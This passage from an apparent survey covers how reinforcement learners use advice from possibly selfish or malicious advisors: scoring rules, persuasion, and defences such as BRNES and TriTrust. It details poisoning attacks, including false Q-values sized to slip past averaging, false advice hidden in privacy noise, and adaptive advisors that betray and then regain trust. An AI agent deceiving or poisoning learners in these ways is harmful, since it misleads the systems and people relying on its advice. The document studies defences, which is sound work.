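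If the advisor only names an action, the designer has to set a trust parameter in advance. More trust makes PROP perform better with good advice and worse with bad advice, and Li and colleagues show that PROP can't avoid this trade-off. If the advisor also supplies Q-values, PROP can compare them with the costs that follow and adjust the permitted distance as it goes. If the baseline's cost is never more than 1.5 times the minimum, then over a long run PROP's cost approaches the minimum when the advice is good, and the upper limit on its cost approaches 1.5 times the minimum when the advice is bad.

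PROP treats an advisor's Q-values as claims it can check, rather than writing them directly into its own table, so the additional information makes the advice safer to use.

The guarantee depends on a baseline policy that recovers from small deviations and a cost function that changes gradually with the action. A robot next to a staircase meets neither condition, because a slightly different move can send it over the edge. A beginner is also unlikely to have a safe baseline policy.

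*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) extends adjustable trust to controllers that plan several steps ahead. The controller learns during operation how much to rely on untrusted predictions. In simulations, it remained stable even when the prediction errors were adversarial.

### Small errors, excessive caution and unreliable feedback

Consistency and robustness describe an algorithm's guarantees for perfect and arbitrarily bad predictions, but most real predictions fall in between. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that an arbitrarily small error can reduce some algorithms' guarantees from the level for perfect predictions to the level for worthless ones. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that the best possible combination of consistency and robustness may give no information about performance when errors are small. It adds that a robust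 algorithm may have a worse guarantee than one that uses no predictions, as in Golowich and Moitra's trade-off.

Standard guarantees can also make algorithms more cautious than necessary, because they cover the worst case over every prediction the algorithm might have received. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Li, Christianson and Li (2025) adjust the trade-off to the prediction the algorithm received. In one test problem, a skier must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. They score an algorithm by multiplying its consistency and robustness ratios. When a trust parameter λ is 0.1, their method improves this score over an earlier method's by a factor of up to 5.5, depending on the prediction. A variant for choosing when to sell at the highest price also tolerates small errors. They have not extended these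 results to reinforcement learning.

Good predictions may not help much if the learner can observe very little. *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity* (Wang, Barik and Tan, 2026) considers a learner that adjusts continuous settings and receives predictions of how each adjustment will change the loss. If the learner sees only one loss per round, its regret over T rounds can still grow as √T even when the predictions are nearly perfect, because noise in its own estimates prevents it from telling how accurate the predictions are.

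All the methods so far let the learner check advice against losses or rewards that it observes itself. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) examines a learner that can't do this, because it has only several sources' judgements of which behaviour is better. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee a regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, where K is the number of episodes, M is the number of sources, and ω is a bound on the total error in their feedback. With 10,000 episodes, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 reduces the first term from 50 to 10. But if ω is 1,000, the limit is 1,000 in both cases, because additional sources average out random noise without removing errors that the learner has no independent way to detect.

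### What protection costs when the advisor is good

Suppose one advisor in a group of ten is always right and the other nine are always wrong. A learner that knew which advisor to follow would make no mistakes. A learner that uses multiplicative weights tuned for 10,000 rounds makes about 54, all but three of them in the first 100 rounds. With 999 bad advisors instead of nine, it makes about 93. These are small numbers over a long run, but a robot that trains for only 100 rounds would make nearly as many mistakes.

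A designer who suspects that a particular advisor is good can lower the limit on regret against that advisor by giving it a larger starting weight. Suppose one of 1,000 advisors starts with half the total weight. With a suitable learning rate, the limit for that advisor falls from 186 to about 106 over 10,000 rounds, and the limit for any other advisor rises only to 195.

Favouring one option increases regret against the others far more when the learner sees only the result of its own action. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that if regret against one of K actions is at most B over n rounds, the worst-case regret against some other action must be at least about nK/B. Ignoring constants, a learner that treats 100 actions equally over a million rounds can limit its regret against each to about 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1,000 for one action raises it to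 at least about 100,000 for another.

Golowich and Moitra's limits let us compare trusting predictions, ignoring them and hedging. Suppose there are again 100 actions and a million rounds, and good predictions contain no misleading actions. Also suppose that in every round, bad predictions lead a fully trusting learner to an action 0.1 worse than the best one.

| Approach | Loss if the predictions are good | Loss if they are bad |
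|---|---|---|
| Trust them completely | 0 | 100,000 |
| Hedge with λ = 0.1 | 3,200 | 31,600 |
| Ignore them | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When the predictions are good, a learner that hedges loses up to 3,200, about a third of the limit for learning without them. If these limits are treated as actual losses, trusting the predictions completely gives the lowest expected loss when the chance that they are bad is below about 4%. Hedging is best between 4% and 24%, and ignoring the predictions is best above that.

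## Giving a self-interested advisor a reason to be honest

Multiplicative weights let a learner do nearly as well as the best advice it receives, but an advisor may know more than its advice reveals. A self-interested advisor has its own goal, such as influence, payment or a particular outcome. If it wants influence, the rule that sets its trust weight can reward misreporting.

### How a trust weight can reward exaggeration

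Suppose a robot asks an advisor each morning how likely a corridor is to be clear. The advisor believes the chance is 70% and wants the robot to give its advice as much weight as possible. The robot later finds out whether the corridor was clear (1) or blocked (0) and multiplies the advisor's weight by 1 − η × loss. The loss could be the absolute difference between the advisor's report and the outcome, or the square of that difference.

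| Advisor's report | Average absolute loss | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An advisor does best by claiming to be certain under absolute loss, but by reporting its true belief under squared loss. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's true belief is the best strategy under it. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) proved in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* that a rule for updating weights makes honesty the advisor's best strategy exactly when it is a proper scoring rule. This holds even if advisors collude to raise their combined weight.

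Exaggeration destroys information the learner needs. If one advisor believes the chance of "clear" is 49% and another believes it is 100%, their average of 74.5% favours "clear". Under absolute loss, the first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the reports tie. Roughgarden and Schrijvers point out that the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss.

A learner that cares about absolute error can use a proper rule to set the weights, but its guarantee is weaker than it would be with honest advisors. With honest advisors, a learner that must pick one outcome each round loses at most about twice as much as the best advisor in the long run. With selfish advisors and the standard absolute-loss rule, it can lose four times as much as the best advisor. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found a proper rule that limits this ratio to 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If the learner may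 hedge between outcomes, the ratio can be as low as 1 with honest advisors, and their best rule for selfish advisors guarantees 2.62. They also proved that, under mild conditions, no rule of this kind can match the guarantee possible with honest advisors, whether or not the rule makes advisors honest.

Typical results may be much better than these worst cases. In a 2017 simulation with ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, the proper rules brought the learner's loss to about 1.02 times the best advisor's. Under the standard rule, with advisors programmed to exaggerate, the ratio stayed between 1.15 and 1.2.

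### Competing for a share of influence

An advisor may care about its share of the total weight, since doubling every advisor's weight leaves its influence unchanged. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, showed that squared loss then no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose ten advisors have equal weights, η is 0.3, and nine of them report 0. If the tenth believes the chance is 50%, it does best by reporting about 57%. When the corridor turns out to be clear, the other nine lose weight, so a good score in that case gives the tenth a larger share. Exaggerating only raises its expected share from 11.06% to 11.08%, however.

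Freeman and colleagues removed even this gain by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × [1 − η (own loss − average loss)]

The average weights each advisor's loss by its share. In effect, every advisor bets a fraction η of its share on its own accuracy. The total share gained by some advisors equals the total lost by others, so the shares still add up to 1 and the learner doesn't need to rescale them. An advisor's expected new share falls linearly with its expected loss, so under squared loss it maximizes that share by reporting honestly.

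For N advisors and T rounds, the regret is at most 2√(T ln N). With ten advisors and 10,000 rounds, that is 303, compared with a limit of 107 for multiplicative weights. In practice the difference may be smaller. Freeman and colleagues replayed people's forecasts for 267 American football games, and their rule performed almost identically to a standard rule of similar form. Both rules received the same forecasts, so the test could not show whether the new rule made anyone more honest.

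The problem is harder if the learner hears only from the advisor it chooses. Freeman and colleagues' method for this case has a regret bound that grows as T^(2/3), and *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proved that no choice of settings can improve that rate. Zimmert and Marinov, in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), modified the method to slightly reduce the loss estimates. This lowered the bound to the order of √(NT ln N), close to the best possible without an honesty requirement.

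### Advisors that plan ahead

Both methods assume that an advisor cares only about its influence in the next round. An advisor that plans further ahead can sometimes gain by misreporting, though in Freeman and colleagues' examples the gain was negligible.

*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that provably keeps advisors honest when they care about being chosen in future rounds, while the learner's average regret shrinks to zero. Before each choice, the learner runs a new lottery over all past rounds. For each past round, it picks one advisor at random and gives that advisor a penalty point with probability 1/2 + loss/4, where loss is that advisor's loss in that round. It then follows the advisor with the fewest points. An honest report gives an advisor its best chance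 of being chosen in any future round.

This guarantee weakens the regret bound when there are many advisors. The bound grows roughly as √(TN) for N advisors over T rounds, so going from 10 advisors to 1,000 multiplies it by ten. The same increase multiplies the bound for multiplicative weights by only 1.7.

Exact honesty may not be worth that trade-off. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) found that standard learning algorithms leave strategic forecasters little to gain from misreporting. It also notes that winner-take-all contests distort incentives. A learner whose advisors want only influence should therefore use a proper scoring rule and avoid giving all the influence to the current leader, but it may not need a lottery.

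### When the advisor cares what the learner does

An advisor with a stake in the learner's action may accept a worse score to get the action it wants. Under squared loss, misreporting a probability by d adds d² to the expected loss, so small lies add very little. Suppose the robot enters the corridor only if the advisor reports at least a 50% chance that it is clear, and the advisor earns a toll of 1 point when the robot enters. If the advisor believes the chance is 40%, reporting 50% raises its expected loss by only 0.01. The score would deter this lie only if each unit of it were worth more than 100 points to the advisor.

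Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what an advisor can credibly communicate when the learner can't score the advice. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because lying carries no penalty. Their main result is that the advisor reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the messages become more informative as the advisor's and learner's goals become more similar.

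Suppose the best speed for the robot on today's floor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the advisor knows it. The advisor wants faster deliveries, so its preferred speed is always 0.1 higher. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual speed and the one it prefers. If the robot followed the advisor's exact figure, the advisor would report a speed 0.1 above the best one. If the robot then subtracted 0.1, the advisor would add more, so the robot can't keep trusting exact figures.

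Limiting the advisor to two coarse messages can give it a reason to be honest. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives the solution for an advisor that wants the robot to go 0.1 faster than the best speed. The advisor sends "slow" when the best speed is below 0.3 and "fast" otherwise, and the robot responds with the middle of the corresponding range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the best speed is 0.25, the advisor would like 0.35. The response to "slow" is 0.2 away from that and the response to "fast" is 0.3 away, so the advisor truthfully sends "slow". If the best speed is exactly 0.3, the advisor would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it has no preference between the messages.

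Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the difference in goals, which is an increase of 0.4 here and leaves no room for a third message. With a difference of 0.01, up to seven messages are believable, and with 0.25 or more, none is informative.

The robot's average loss is 0.083 without advice and 0.031 with the two messages. If it obeyed, the advisor would get its preferred speed every time and the robot would lose only 0.1², or 0.01. In this case, the robot does better by obeying than by being suspicious, even though its suspicion is justified. Obeying also beats having no advice as long as the difference in goals is below about 0.29, but the robot has to know that the difference is small. Aybas and Callander (2024) found in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* that when the decision-maker has many options and knows little about them, there is an equilibrium in which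 the advisor gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen.

Unreliable delivery can improve cheap talk with a self-interested advisor, although it does only harm when the advisor is helpful. Blume and colleagues show that replacing one message in 126 with a random one makes a third message believable and slightly lowers the robot's loss, from 0.0308 to 0.0300. Because the lowest message might be an error, the robot responds less strongly to it, which brings its response closer to what the advisor wants.

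### Advisors that commit to a rule

The advisor also suffers from not being believed. In the speed example it loses 0.041 on average, but it would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to telling the truth. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of persuasion, the advisor can make such a commitment. Before it sees the situation, it chooses the rule that serves it best and publishes what it will recommend in each possible situation.

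Suppose the corridor is clear on 30% of days. The robot gains 1 point by entering a clear corridor, loses 1 by entering a blocked one, and gets 0 by going round. The advisor earns its toll whenever the robot enters. The robot would never enter without advice, but with honest advice it would enter on 30% of days and gain an average of 0.3 points a day.

The advisor can do better for itself by recommending the corridor whenever it is clear and also on three-sevenths of the days when it is blocked. The robot knows this rule and checks whether following a recommendation pays:

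0.3 × 1 × (+1) + 0.7 × 3/7 × (−1) = 0

Entering is just as good as going round, so the robot follows the recommendation. It enters on 60% of days, twice as often as with honest advice, and earns nothing on average. If the advisor lied any more often, the robot would stop following its advice. The advisor gets all the benefit even though the robot interprets the advice correctly.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Information Design*, extended this model to sequences of decisions and called the result a Markov persuasion process. In one example, a ride-sharing platform knows where passengers are but can't order drivers to go there. At each step, a new driver arrives, the platform commits to a rule and recommends an action, and the driver's choice affects the next state. The platform plans backwards from the last step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but considers only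 recommendations that each driver would want to follow. It may give up some benefit now to reach a better state later.

In Wu and colleagues' model, the advisor has to learn its own rewards, how the state changes, and how likely each situation is. Their algorithm explores untested recommendations by being optimistic about their value. It is pessimistic about the odds, and uses only rules that drivers would follow under every estimate consistent with the data. If the data put the chance of a clear corridor between 25% and 35%, the advisor has to assume 25%. When the corridor is blocked, the advisor can then recommend it only a third of the time, so the robot benefits from the advice if the true chance is higher than 25%. The advisor's regret grows as √T, but this guarantee doesn't limit the loss of the agent it advises.

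An advisor whose goal differs from the learner's may also be acting for the common good. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) considers a platform that wants some users to try uncertain options so that later users can benefit. Each user stays only briefly and would prefer the option that looks best now. The paper aims to make following the recommendation approximately the best choice for each user, provided the others follow theirs.

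### What a beginner can check

These results require different things of the learner, and a learner that doesn't yet know its own Q-values may lack all of them.

| Method | What someone has to check | Does the advisor have to return? | What a beginner may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules | The outcome the advisor predicted | Yes, if its only reward is future influence | Outcomes of actions it didn't take |
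| Cheap talk | Nothing | No | Knowledge of both sides' goals |
| Committed persuasion | That the advisor follows its published rule | No | Knowledge of its own rewards and the odds |

To score an advisor, the learner needs a prediction it can test, such as "if you turn right, you have an 80% chance of reaching the charger within ten moves," rather than just the instruction "turn right." A robot given this prediction can test it only by turning right, and the result also depends on how well it makes the remaining moves. An advisor with a stake in one route could predict such a low chance of success for the other that the robot never tries it. Occasional random exploration would expose some of these lies, but it would also lead to some bad moves.

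The prospect of future influence also gives an advisor no reason to be honest if it won't advise the learner again. The learner could instead reward the advisor after seeing the outcome, if the learner can give something the advisor values.

When nobody can observe the right answer, a method called peer prediction scores answers by comparing them with other participants' answers, so a robot with a single advisor can't use it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the method to language models and proves that honesty is approximately the best strategy in a large enough group, even when the participants start from somewhat different beliefs.

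Persuasion is riskier for a beginner than for the drivers in Wu and colleagues' model, who know their own rewards. A robot that has never entered a blocked corridor may still value that outcome at 0 instead of −1, so any recommendation to enter seems worth following. The advisor can then recommend the corridor every day, and the robot loses 0.4 points a day until it learns the outcome's true value. Wu and colleagues suggest that ethics, law or reputation should keep an advisor within the limits even when its audience can't check them, but relying on these partly brings back the assumption that the advisor is cooperative.

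Unlike those drivers, a learner that meets the same advisor every day can refuse to listen until the advice improves. Wu and colleagues assume that each driver appears only once, partly because earlier work had shown that even approximating the advisor's best rule is computationally intractable in general when the audience plans ahead.

None of the studies cited here tests a self-interested advisor on a reinforcement learner that is still learning its task. The evidence comes from proofs, simulated forecasters and replayed forecasts, in which the learner's actions don't change what happens next. Komiyama and colleagues' proof also requires advisors to believe that the rounds are independent, which is rarely true for a robot whose last move determines where it is now.

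A beginner needs to know less when the advisor's evidence is verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with disclosure, in which an advisor can withhold information but can't lie. If the advisor has to send a live camera image with its recommendation, the robot can check whether the corridor is blocked, and can treat a missing image as a warning. It can do this without knowing what the advisor wants, as long as it can recognise an obstacle.

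## Defending learners against malicious advisors

A self-interested advisor may tell the truth if honesty serves its goal, but a malicious advisor wants the learner to fail, so the learner can give it little reason to be honest. The learner has to identify which advisor is lying or limit the harm that false advice can cause. Few researchers have tested either approach on agents that are still learning their task.

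### The first studies with hostile advisors

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning*, put malicious agents into a group of learning agents that could advise one another. The malicious agents gave false advice to slow the others' learning. According to Hossain, La and colleagues (2023), in *BRNES*, the defence treats the choice of advisor as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. The defence also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that changing one record has little effect on the result.

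The strength of that guarantee depends on a number ε. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Suppose each message from an advisor is one record, ε is 1, and honest advice would lead the robot to make a certain bad move 5% of the time. One false message can then raise that to at most 13.6%. But the limit applies to each message separately, so over ten messages from the same advisor the factor grows to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to constrain the probability of the bad move. The noise also limits a good advisor's influence as much as a malicious one's.

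Ye and colleagues report that their method reduced the malicious agents' effect and preserved the other agents' learning. Hossain and colleagues object that an attacker who plans around the method's noise can exploit it.

*Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning* (Cheng and Li, 2021) gives the learner a single advisor, so the learner has no other advice to compare. The paper treats choosing bad advice as an optimisation problem, and the resulting advice significantly affected the learner under all three models of how it asks for advice. *Peer Learning* (Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) describes the attacker's aim as lowering the learner's long-term reward without changing its immediate reward.

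Malicious advice is hard for a beginner to recognise. Suppose the robot is two moves from the charger and the advisor says "left", away from it. The robot receives a reward of −0.1 whether it goes left or right, and if its table is still full of zeros, either move changes an entry from 0 to −0.01. Once the table is accurate, "right" is worth 8.9 and "left" only 7.02, so the robot can easily tell that the advice is bad. By then, however, it has already learned most of what it needed advice for.

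Later studies vary the knowledge an attacker needs and the goal it pursues. Lei (2024), in *A Study on Learning Knowledge-based Security in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an attack in which a team member uses only information the agents already share to cooperate. In *Risk‐aware autonomous search and rescue with multiagent reinforcement learning* (2025), attackers give searchers false target locations. The attackers earn rewards for delaying the searchers and making them revisit places they have already covered, so the designer sets a hostile intention the same way others set a helpful one.

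### Diluting false Q-values

Hossain and colleagues designed BRNES to defend teams that exchange Q-values. They assume that the attackers know the available actions, the rewards, the location of the goal and the learner's current state, and send false Q-values that make a bad action look best. They point out that a very high false value is easy to detect, while a modest one may have no effect.

The learner asks only agents inside a zone around it. The zone moves with the learner, and every agent starts each episode in a random place, so an attacker can't easily stay close to one victim. The learner then averages the Q-values it receives for each action and mixes the average into its own table:

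new Q = w × own Q + (1 − w) × average advised Q

In the 2023 experiments, w was 0.85. Suppose the robot is just left of the charger and already has accurate entries of 10 for "right" and 7.91 for "down". Four advisors answer. All four agree about "right", and three honest ones send 7.91 for "down", but the fourth sends 50. Leaving privacy noise aside, the average for "down" is (3 × 7.91 + 50) / 4 = 18.43, and the new entry is

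0.85 × 7.91 + 0.15 × 18.43 = 9.49

The robot still goes right. If it had replaced its entry with the liar's number, it would have gone down.

The weight w slows the liar but doesn't stop it. If the robot asks again on its next visit and gets the same answers, the entry rises to 10.83 and the robot goes down. Its own experience then lowers the entry to 10.54, but a third request raises it to 11.72. The liar's number makes up 3.75% of the weight in the new entry, so any number above about 64 is enough to change the robot's choice on the first request.

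An average is a weak safeguard because one extreme value can shift it by any amount. The median of the four reports would be 7.91 whatever the liar sent. The learner could also reject values higher than any possible reward, but a liar could still understate the value of the best move.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) uses a rule closer to the median for teams of agents that divide up a user's task. For each part of the task, the system selects the answer that agrees best with a large enough subset of the others. This defeats attackers as long as they are a minority and the honest agents' answers cluster around the right one. The clustering assumption fits a team of beginners poorly, because their Q-values can differ widely early in training. Stronger attacks that adapt to the defence remain an open problem.

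Attackers can be a minority of the whole team but a majority of one learner's neighbours. Suppose four of ten agents are attackers and an honest learner has three neighbours, drawn at random from the other nine. The chance that at least two of the three are attackers is about 40%, and in that case even the median of the advice the learner receives can be false.

### What BRNES achieved

Hossain and colleagues tested BRNES on grids with moving obstacles. Each episode ended when every agent had reached the goal. They compared BRNES with AdhocTD, in which learners follow a majority vote, and with Ye and colleagues' differential advising method, which lets agents use advice from slightly different states. The table gives the average learning time, in seconds, before agents reached the goal on a 10-by-10 grid with ten agents.

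| Share of attackers | AdhocTD | Differential advising | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | 1,033 | 1,189 |
| 30% | 14,846 | 2,470 | 1,598 |
| 40% | 15,640 | 2,660 | 1,878 |

With 40% attackers, AdhocTD took about 21 times as long as it did without them, while BRNES took 1.6 times as long. With no attackers, BRNES was the slowest of the three methods, so its protection slows a team down even when there is no attack. If the only possibilities were no attackers and 40% attackers, BRNES would save time on average once the chance of an attack exceeded about 3%. That threshold would be 12% on the 5-by-5 grid and 10% on the 30-by-30 grid.

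These comparisons leave out an agent that ignores advice, so they can't show whether a team with 40% attackers should use BRNES or stop sharing advice. They also don't separate the effects of the moving zone and the weight w. With the settings in these experiments, an agent asked for advice only in states it had visited at least 100 times. This may also have helped, because the agent already had some experience to compare with false advice.

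The privacy noise also makes the results harder to interpret. Hossain and colleagues added it to stop a hostile learner from reconstructing an advisor's Q-values through repeated questions. Without noise, such a learner could infer an advisor's movements more than 70% of the time. But the noise distorts honest advice too. By their formula, with four actions and ε = 1, an advisor sends the true value for an action only 30% of the time, compared with 25% if it picked one of the four values at random. Otherwise it sends the value of another action. On average, the reported difference between two actions shrinks to about 7% of the true difference. BRNES may therefore resist malicious advisors partly because its learners get little guidance from any advisor about which action is best.

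Hossain and La (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that attackers can hide false advice in the noise added to protect privacy. On a 10-by-10 grid, this false advice increased the average number of steps to the goal by 51% with 20% attackers and by 64% with 40% attackers.

### Judging peers by results

BRNES gives all advisors in a zone the same weight, however often they have lied. Peer Learning, the method of Derstroff and colleagues, tries to identify the liars. Each agent in a group practises alone in its own copy of the task, starting from scratch. At every step it asks all the others what they would do, adds its own preferred action to the list, and picks one. The chance of picking a suggestion rises with its trust weight, and Derstroff and colleagues propose three ways of setting that weight:

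- **Critic:** the learner uses its own Q-value for the suggested action. This judges the advice and ignores who gave it.
- **Trust value:** the learner keeps a number for each advisor and updates it after following that advisor's suggestion.
- **Agent value:** the whole group shares one number for each advisor, so every learner benefits from the others' experience.

The update for the second and third weights is

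new trust = (1 − α) × old trust + α × (r + γ Q(s′, a′))

where r is the reward for following the suggestion, s′ is the state it led to, and a′ is what the learner would do there. The last bracket estimates how much reward the learner can still expect after taking the advice.

That estimate depends on where the learner was as well as on the advice. If an honest advisor sends the robot the right way when it is four moves from the charger, the result is worth 7.02. If a liar sends it the wrong way from the square beside the charger, the result is worth 7.91, so the liar gets the higher trust value. Derstroff and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the value of what the learner would have done by itself. The honest advisor then scores 7.02 − 7.02 = 0, and the liar scores 7.91 − 10 = −2.09.

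The 2023 test used a square room with the goal at a random point on the edge. One adversary always told the other agents to move away from the goal. The only reward came from reaching the goal, so following this advice had no effect on an agent's reward until it failed to get there. Learners that combined all three weights with the correction learned to ignore the adversary and still did better than an agent learning alone.

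Derstroff and colleagues set α, the trust learning rate, to 0.99, so a trust value depends almost entirely on the latest result. Everything before the last two results contributes one part in 10,000. An advisor therefore can't build up trust with good advice and exploit it later. But an honest advisor with a hundred good suggestions behind it can lose the learner's trust after one unlucky outcome, and a dishonest one can regain it with one good suggestion. The critic makes up for much of this missing history, because the learner's Q-values accumulate experience.

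When no adversary was present, whom the learners trusted made surprisingly little difference. The table gives average reward over all of training in the 2023 experiments. In the first four tasks, simulated bodies learn to walk or run.

| Task | Learning alone | Peer Learning with trust weights | Picking a suggestion at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,014 | 9,129 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 2,160 | 1,970 |
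| Ant | 2,694 | 2,459 | 2,109 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,123 | 2,483 |
| Room, 21 by 21 | 46 | 72 | 68 |
| Room, 27 by 27 | 32 | 58 | 69 |

Choosing advice at random worked nearly as well as using the trust weights in most tasks. In the largest room it did better by 11 points over 15 runs, which is probably more than chance. Much of the benefit seems to come from trying other agents' advice, regardless of how it is chosen, perhaps because this makes exploration more varied. In two tasks, learning alone did better than either method.

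Random choice would be a poor defence, though. If a learner picks at random among four suggestions and one is always a step backwards, the learner takes three steps forward for every step back even if the other three are perfect, so each trip takes about twice as long. The case for trust weights therefore rests on the adversary experiment, which had a single attacker that always behaved the same way.

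### Turning a liar's advice around

A learner that identifies a lying advisor can benefit from its advice instead of just ignoring it. For example, if the advisor always recommends the wrong branch at a two-way fork, the learner can always choose correctly by taking the other branch.

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) applies this idea to trainers who tell a learner whether its last action was right or wrong. The learner estimates how often each trainer is correct by comparing the trainer's judgements with what it has learned from rewards. In simulated tests on a small version of Pac-Man, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. A trainer who was right half the time would be useless. When the learner assumed that every trainer was right 80%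 of the time, inaccurate trainers severely harmed its performance.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, extend the idea to a learner that has no reward to check against. Several experts each watch pairs of short performances and say which one is better. From these judgements, the program has to learn both the reward and how far to trust each expert. It models the probability that an expert prefers performance A to performance B as

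P = 1 / (1 + e^(−trust × (R(A) − R(B))))

where R is the reward the program has learned so far. Suppose A is better than B by 2 points. An expert with a trust of 1 prefers A 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 prefers it 50% of the time, and one with a trust of −1 prefers it only 12% of the time. When the last expert prefers B, the program treats this as evidence for A.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target. Three experts were reliable and one always preferred the worse performance. The method, TriTrust, succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. The best of three other methods succeeded about half as often as TriTrust, and the other two barely succeeded. In a walking task with little feedback, replacing one of three random experts with one that consistently lied raised the score from 263 to 533.

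An expert that lies only sometimes is harder to use than one that always lies. When one of four experts reversed its judgements at random 25% or 50% of the time, TriTrust's trust value for that expert ended near zero or slightly positive. TriTrust gave the expert's judgements less weight but couldn't correct them by reversing them all, because that would make the honest ones wrong. An expert that lied only about performances near a staircase could keep a high trust value, because TriTrust applies a single trust value to all of an expert's judgements. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

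The method also needs more reliable experts than liars. Flipping the signs of every expert's trust and the entire reward leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the true version can't be determined from the judgements alone. TriTrust starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so the larger group determines the direction it learns. With three reliable experts and one liar, it learned the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three liars, it learned the reverse every time and treated the honest expert as the liar. When the reward started with large random values instead of zero, TriTrust learned the right direction in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one liar.

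Inversion is also much less useful for action advice than for comparisons. If a known liar says that A is better than B, the learner can conclude that B is better. If the liar tells a robot with four possible moves to go right, the robot can rule out only that move, which raises its chance of guessing the best move from 25% to 33%.

### An advisor that helps and then betrays

In the experiments on BRNES, Peer Learning and TriTrust, hostile advisors behaved the same way throughout. A more patient attacker could give good advice for months and then lie. No experiment described here tests the defences against such an attacker, but their update rules allow some estimates of how they would respond.

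If a learner rates advisors by their average record, an advisor that has given good advice for a long time can turn malicious and still keep a high rating for a while. Suppose one advisor is right 1,000 times and then always lies, while a rival is right 90% of the time. The first advisor's average stays at or above 90% for 111 lies. If each new result instead counts for 10% of the rating, the first advisor falls behind after two lies. Peer Learning gives each new result a weight of 0.99, so one lie is enough, provided the learner's Q-values are accurate enough to show that the result was bad.

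BRNES keeps no record of advisors' past advice, so an attacker can't gain influence by giving good advice first. In the four-advisor example, a malicious advisor has 3.75% influence however long it has been advising. The drawback is that the learner also can't rely more on advisors that have proved reliable.

Inversion, in which the learner reverses advice from a source it believes is usually wrong, works worst when an advisor switches between honest and false advice. If an expert gives TriTrust 1,000 honest comparisons and then 100 reversed ones, 91% of the expert's record is still honest, and a program that weights the whole record equally will keep trusting the expert. Yamagata and colleagues reduce the weight of older evidence by 2% at each update so that their estimate of a trainer's accuracy can follow changes in behaviour. If every update reflected only current behaviour, the estimate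 for a trainer who switched from 95% right to 5% right would fall below one-half after about 35 updates. In practice it would take longer, because the calculation also uses old feedback stored for each state. Once the estimate falls below one-half, the learner inverts everything it has stored from that trainer, including the honest feedback. A known liar can also exploit inversion by starting to tell the truth, because the learner will reverse the correct advice.

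Multiplicative weights, which reduce an advisor's influence after every mistake, handle a single betrayal well. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, study a system that takes a weighted average of predictions from an honest advisor and a malicious one that always knows the right answer. They prove that, over a long run, lying in every round does almost as much damage as any other plan the malicious advisor could fix in advance.

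A malicious advisor gains little by giving honest advice before it starts lying, because it has to give good advice to earn its influence. Suppose each mistake halves an advisor's weight, and the honest advisor is right 90% of the time. Over 10,000 rounds, following the honest advisor alone would lead to about 1,000 mistakes. An advisor that always lies adds only about 1.3 mistakes before its weight becomes negligible. One that gives honest advice first, for any length of time, adds at most 1.8.

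An adaptive attacker is much more dangerous. If it lies when its weight equals the honest advisor's and tells the truth when its weight is lower, it never permanently loses its influence. In the same example, it adds about 150 mistakes. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) proves that the standard rule can't resist an attacker that decides in each round whether to lie. An adaptive version of the rule does better and is close to the best possible in the long run. A defence that passes a test with one betrayal may therefore still fail against an advisor that repeatedly lies and then tells the truth to regain its influence.

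These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious, but one fall down the stairs can outweigh the benefit of a thousand good suggestions. A trust weight can't prevent such a fall because it changes only after the learner has followed the advice and seen the result.

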